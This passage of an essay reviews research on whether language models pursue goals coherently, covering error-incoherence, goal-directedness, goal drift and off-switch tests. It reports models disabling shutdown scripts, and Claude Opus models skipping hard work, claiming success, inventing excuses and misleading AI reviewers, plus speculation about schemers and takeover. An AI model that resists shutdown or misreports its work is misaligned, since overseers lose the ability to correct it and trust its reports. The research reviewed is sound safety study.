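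They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor had promised to pay for a particular outcome if its entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

- Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.
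- Entries written after strong encouragement to do well beat those without it 76.8% of the time.
- Entries that would lead to something harmful beat entries with no promised outcome only 40.5% of the time.

So the models could do better work, and the judges could recognise it, but the prospect of an outcome the models preferred did not improve their work. This counts against the view that a consistent ranking of outcomes is already a goal. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but that would not explain why their work got worse when the outcome was harmful. A larger limitation of the experiment is that writing a slightly better essay is a minor way to affect the world, and a model might act differently if it had a more direct way to get what it preferred.

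There is already some evidence of this. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models did a task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. Their values evidently affected their effort there, even if not the quality of the essays.

Models' answers to questions can also be a misleading guide to how they will act in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in the final round with predictions based on their answers. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted. Planning for later rounds can't explain this, because there were none.

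*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) separates a model's mistaken beliefs from its unwanted preferences by pairing its beliefs with a utility function estimated from its choices. According to its discussion, models can visibly fall short of maximizing expected utility. Wang and colleagues describe the coherence the paper found as only moderate.

Models' rankings are becoming more consistent within some kinds of question, but they often don't carry over to other kinds or to the work the models do. Developers could make them carry over more, deliberately or not, by training models on long tasks in which the same values matter throughout.

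### Do models make the same mistake every time?

An AI that competently pursues the wrong goal should err in a predictable direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models' mistakes are predictable in this way or vary from one attempt to the next. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes between runs.

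Suppose three models each have four attempts at setting a heater to 20 degrees:

| Model | Settings | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23, 23, 23, 23 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 17, 23, 17, 23 | 20 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 20, 24, 20, 24 | 22 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Bias is the distance between the model's average setting and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between each setting and the model's average. The total error, the average squared distance from 20 degrees, equals bias squared plus variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of this calculation.

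#### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Part of the explanation is that hard questions take longer. But Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the *same* science question or software repair. The longer attempts were about as successful overall, but their errors were much less consistent. Telling most of the models to reason for longer made their errors slightly more consistent, so extra reasoning doesn't always make a model more erratic.

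Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

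In a blog post, Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to have. Their example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worried that developers might train an AI on a badly chosen goal, which it would then pursue consistently.

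#### What the measure leaves out

RobertM, a LessWrong contributor, replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this kind of incoherence has little to do with whether an AI pursues goals. Incoherence here means the share of a model's error that is random, however small the total error. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is random, but it almost never goes far wrong, so it could pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent.

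On any single coding test, an agent's error-incoherence rises as the agent gets better at passing the test. The agent's program scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the agent passes with probability *p*, its average error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of error from variance is *p*. An agent that passes nine times out of ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0. This makes comparisons between weak and strong models hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain the result about longer attempts, since those had similar scores to the shorter ones.

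RobertM also objected that, in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent or stayed equally consistent as models grew. In the experiment with small networks, bias came from a lack of ability, not a wrong aim. The paper also largely assumed that models would not scheme. A scheming model would answer correctly whenever it expected its trainers to check, so its errors in ordinary tests would reveal little about its aims.

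The paper's authors accepted some of these points in a reply written on their behalf. They conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" but still concludes that advanced AI systems will probably fail in ways that don't serve any stable goal.

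Another reader defended a looser sense of "coherence", meaning how well a system's parts work together. Google is probably less coherent in this sense than it was with fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more now. An AI could likewise become less coherent as it became more capable. The reader did not find this reassuring, because people can ignore the interests of an ant colony even if their own lives are poorly organised.

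Hägele and colleagues give a good reason not to expect perfect maximizers soon. Small random errors add up over a long task unless something corrects them. One remedy is to average several attempts. If model C averaged four independent attempts, its variance would fall from 4 to 1, and the share of its error from variance would fall from 50% to 20%. But an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

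An AI system can, however, check a plan before acting on it and notice when something has gone wrong. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train these skills, and models have become much better at long tasks since the experiments in the summer of 2025. The results therefore support the critics' description of the models of that time but are poor evidence about systems that can correct their own mistakes.

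### Do models put all their ability into a task?

A maximizer would use everything it could do to achieve its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how close models come to this when a user gives them a goal. They defined goal-directedness as

(*R* − *R*₀)/(*R*max − *R*₀)

where *R* is how well the model does, *R*₀ is how well it would do by acting at random, and *R*max is how well it could do if it used all its relevant abilities. A weak model can therefore be fully goal-directed if it does its best.

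In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measurements of the blocks were unreliable, but it could repeat them as often as it liked. Suppose that random choices produce a tower of 15 centimetres on average, that the model measures well enough to build one of 17 centimetres, and that it builds one of 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could achieve by testing each necessary skill separately, for example by asking it only to find the height of one block.

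Most of the eight models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness, especially in tasks that required gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but moved on after taking one of each block. Instructions to "really go for it" helped only a little.

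These models stopped checking too soon, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, which could never stop checking its count. That difference favours the critics, although the models may have been pursuing goals other than building the tower. Everitt and colleagues measured effort only toward the goal in the instructions, and acknowledged that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly.

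Some models were more goal-directed than others, and their ranking was roughly the same across tasks. It was also broadly similar in a test where a tower fell down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Goal-directedness may therefore be a fairly general trait, which developers could increase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses, so the results don't cover the kind of model that companies later developed into more capable agents.

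#### Keeping a goal

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a language-model agent's behaviour and internal activity. The agent coped well when researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and it also coped with tasks that required reaching one goal on the way to another. But harder tasks affected its behaviour, and irrelevant objects that resembled goals distracted it.

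Other experiments test how long an agent keeps a goal. *Technical Report* (2025) studied "goal drift" by having agents trade shares in a simulated market while exposing them to competing objectives. All the agents drifted to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep to its goal well for up to 100,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes), while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. The agents were more likely to fail to sell shares that no longer fitted their goal than to buy the wrong ones.

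More recent agents did better in a similar simulation, where they had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that they strongly resisted pressure to abandon this goal. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its behaviour and did not return to the original goal.

The improvement supports the prediction that developers will build agents that hold on to a goal for longer. The second result is harder to reconcile with an agent that protects its own goal, because the record of someone else's work was enough to change what the agent pursued. This makes the agent easier for people to redirect, but also easier for another AI or an attacker to redirect.

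### What drives agents at work?

Tests of resistance to shutdown come closer to the situation in the classic off-switch reply. In a typical test, an agent is working through small tasks when it discovers that a script will switch off its computer before it finishes. Some models have disabled the script in some runs, even when told to allow the shutdown, while others have let it run. How often models resist depends heavily on the wording of their instructions.

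These tests confirm the modest version of the off-switch reply, since the models that resisted were not maximizers by any of the measures above. They don't establish that the models wanted to survive. An agent that has learned to work around every obstacle may treat a shutdown script as another obstacle, like a missing file. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test whether it also resists when all its tasks are complete. The strong influence of wording suggests that a fixed desire to keep running is not the main cause. But an agent that resists only to finish its work could still be dangerous if the work were important or took months.

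Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) reports that when its writer left Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to work alone on large projects, the models often skipped the difficult parts, said they had finished, and played down any problems. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated without making this clear. For example, when Opus 4.5 had to reproduce a research paper's results and run further tests, it often left out substantial parts without saying so.

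When the writer asked the model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. But when another AI reviewed its work, the model often made excuses, such as a nonexistent time limit. Its reports sometimes persuaded reviewers that it had succeeded, occasionally even when they had been told to look for that kind of cheating.

Redwood Research calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suggests that most of it comes from "a kludge of motivations" that did well in training. On this account, the models have no single goal of appearing successful and are not deliberately sabotaging anyone. Training rewarded them for work that looked good to a grader, and on hard-to-check tasks, skipping a difficult part may score better than visibly failing at it.

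The account fits well with both shard theory and Pope's view that a model learns whatever its trainers reward. But it rests mainly on one person's experience with two models, in unusually long and difficult projects, and the writer calls the explanation speculative. It is often hard to tell whether a model chose to skip something or was unable to do it. A controlled experiment could test whether the habit changes with how strictly the grader checks the work in training.

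Redwood Research thought a mixture of motives could still be dangerous. As AI systems take on longer projects, training could reward them for looking successful over longer periods, and a model might learn to tamper with the evidence people would later use to judge it. Eventually, taking control from people could be the most reliable way to look successful. The AI would not need to have had a single goal from the beginning, but its initial jumble of habits would have to develop into something broader.

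Developers will probably remove the most obvious faults first. Redwood Research gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems it described would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought it very likely that similar problems would persist in work that even experts find hard to judge. Removing only the visible faults might also favour models, such as schemers, that cheat in training and behave well wherever people are likely to notice.
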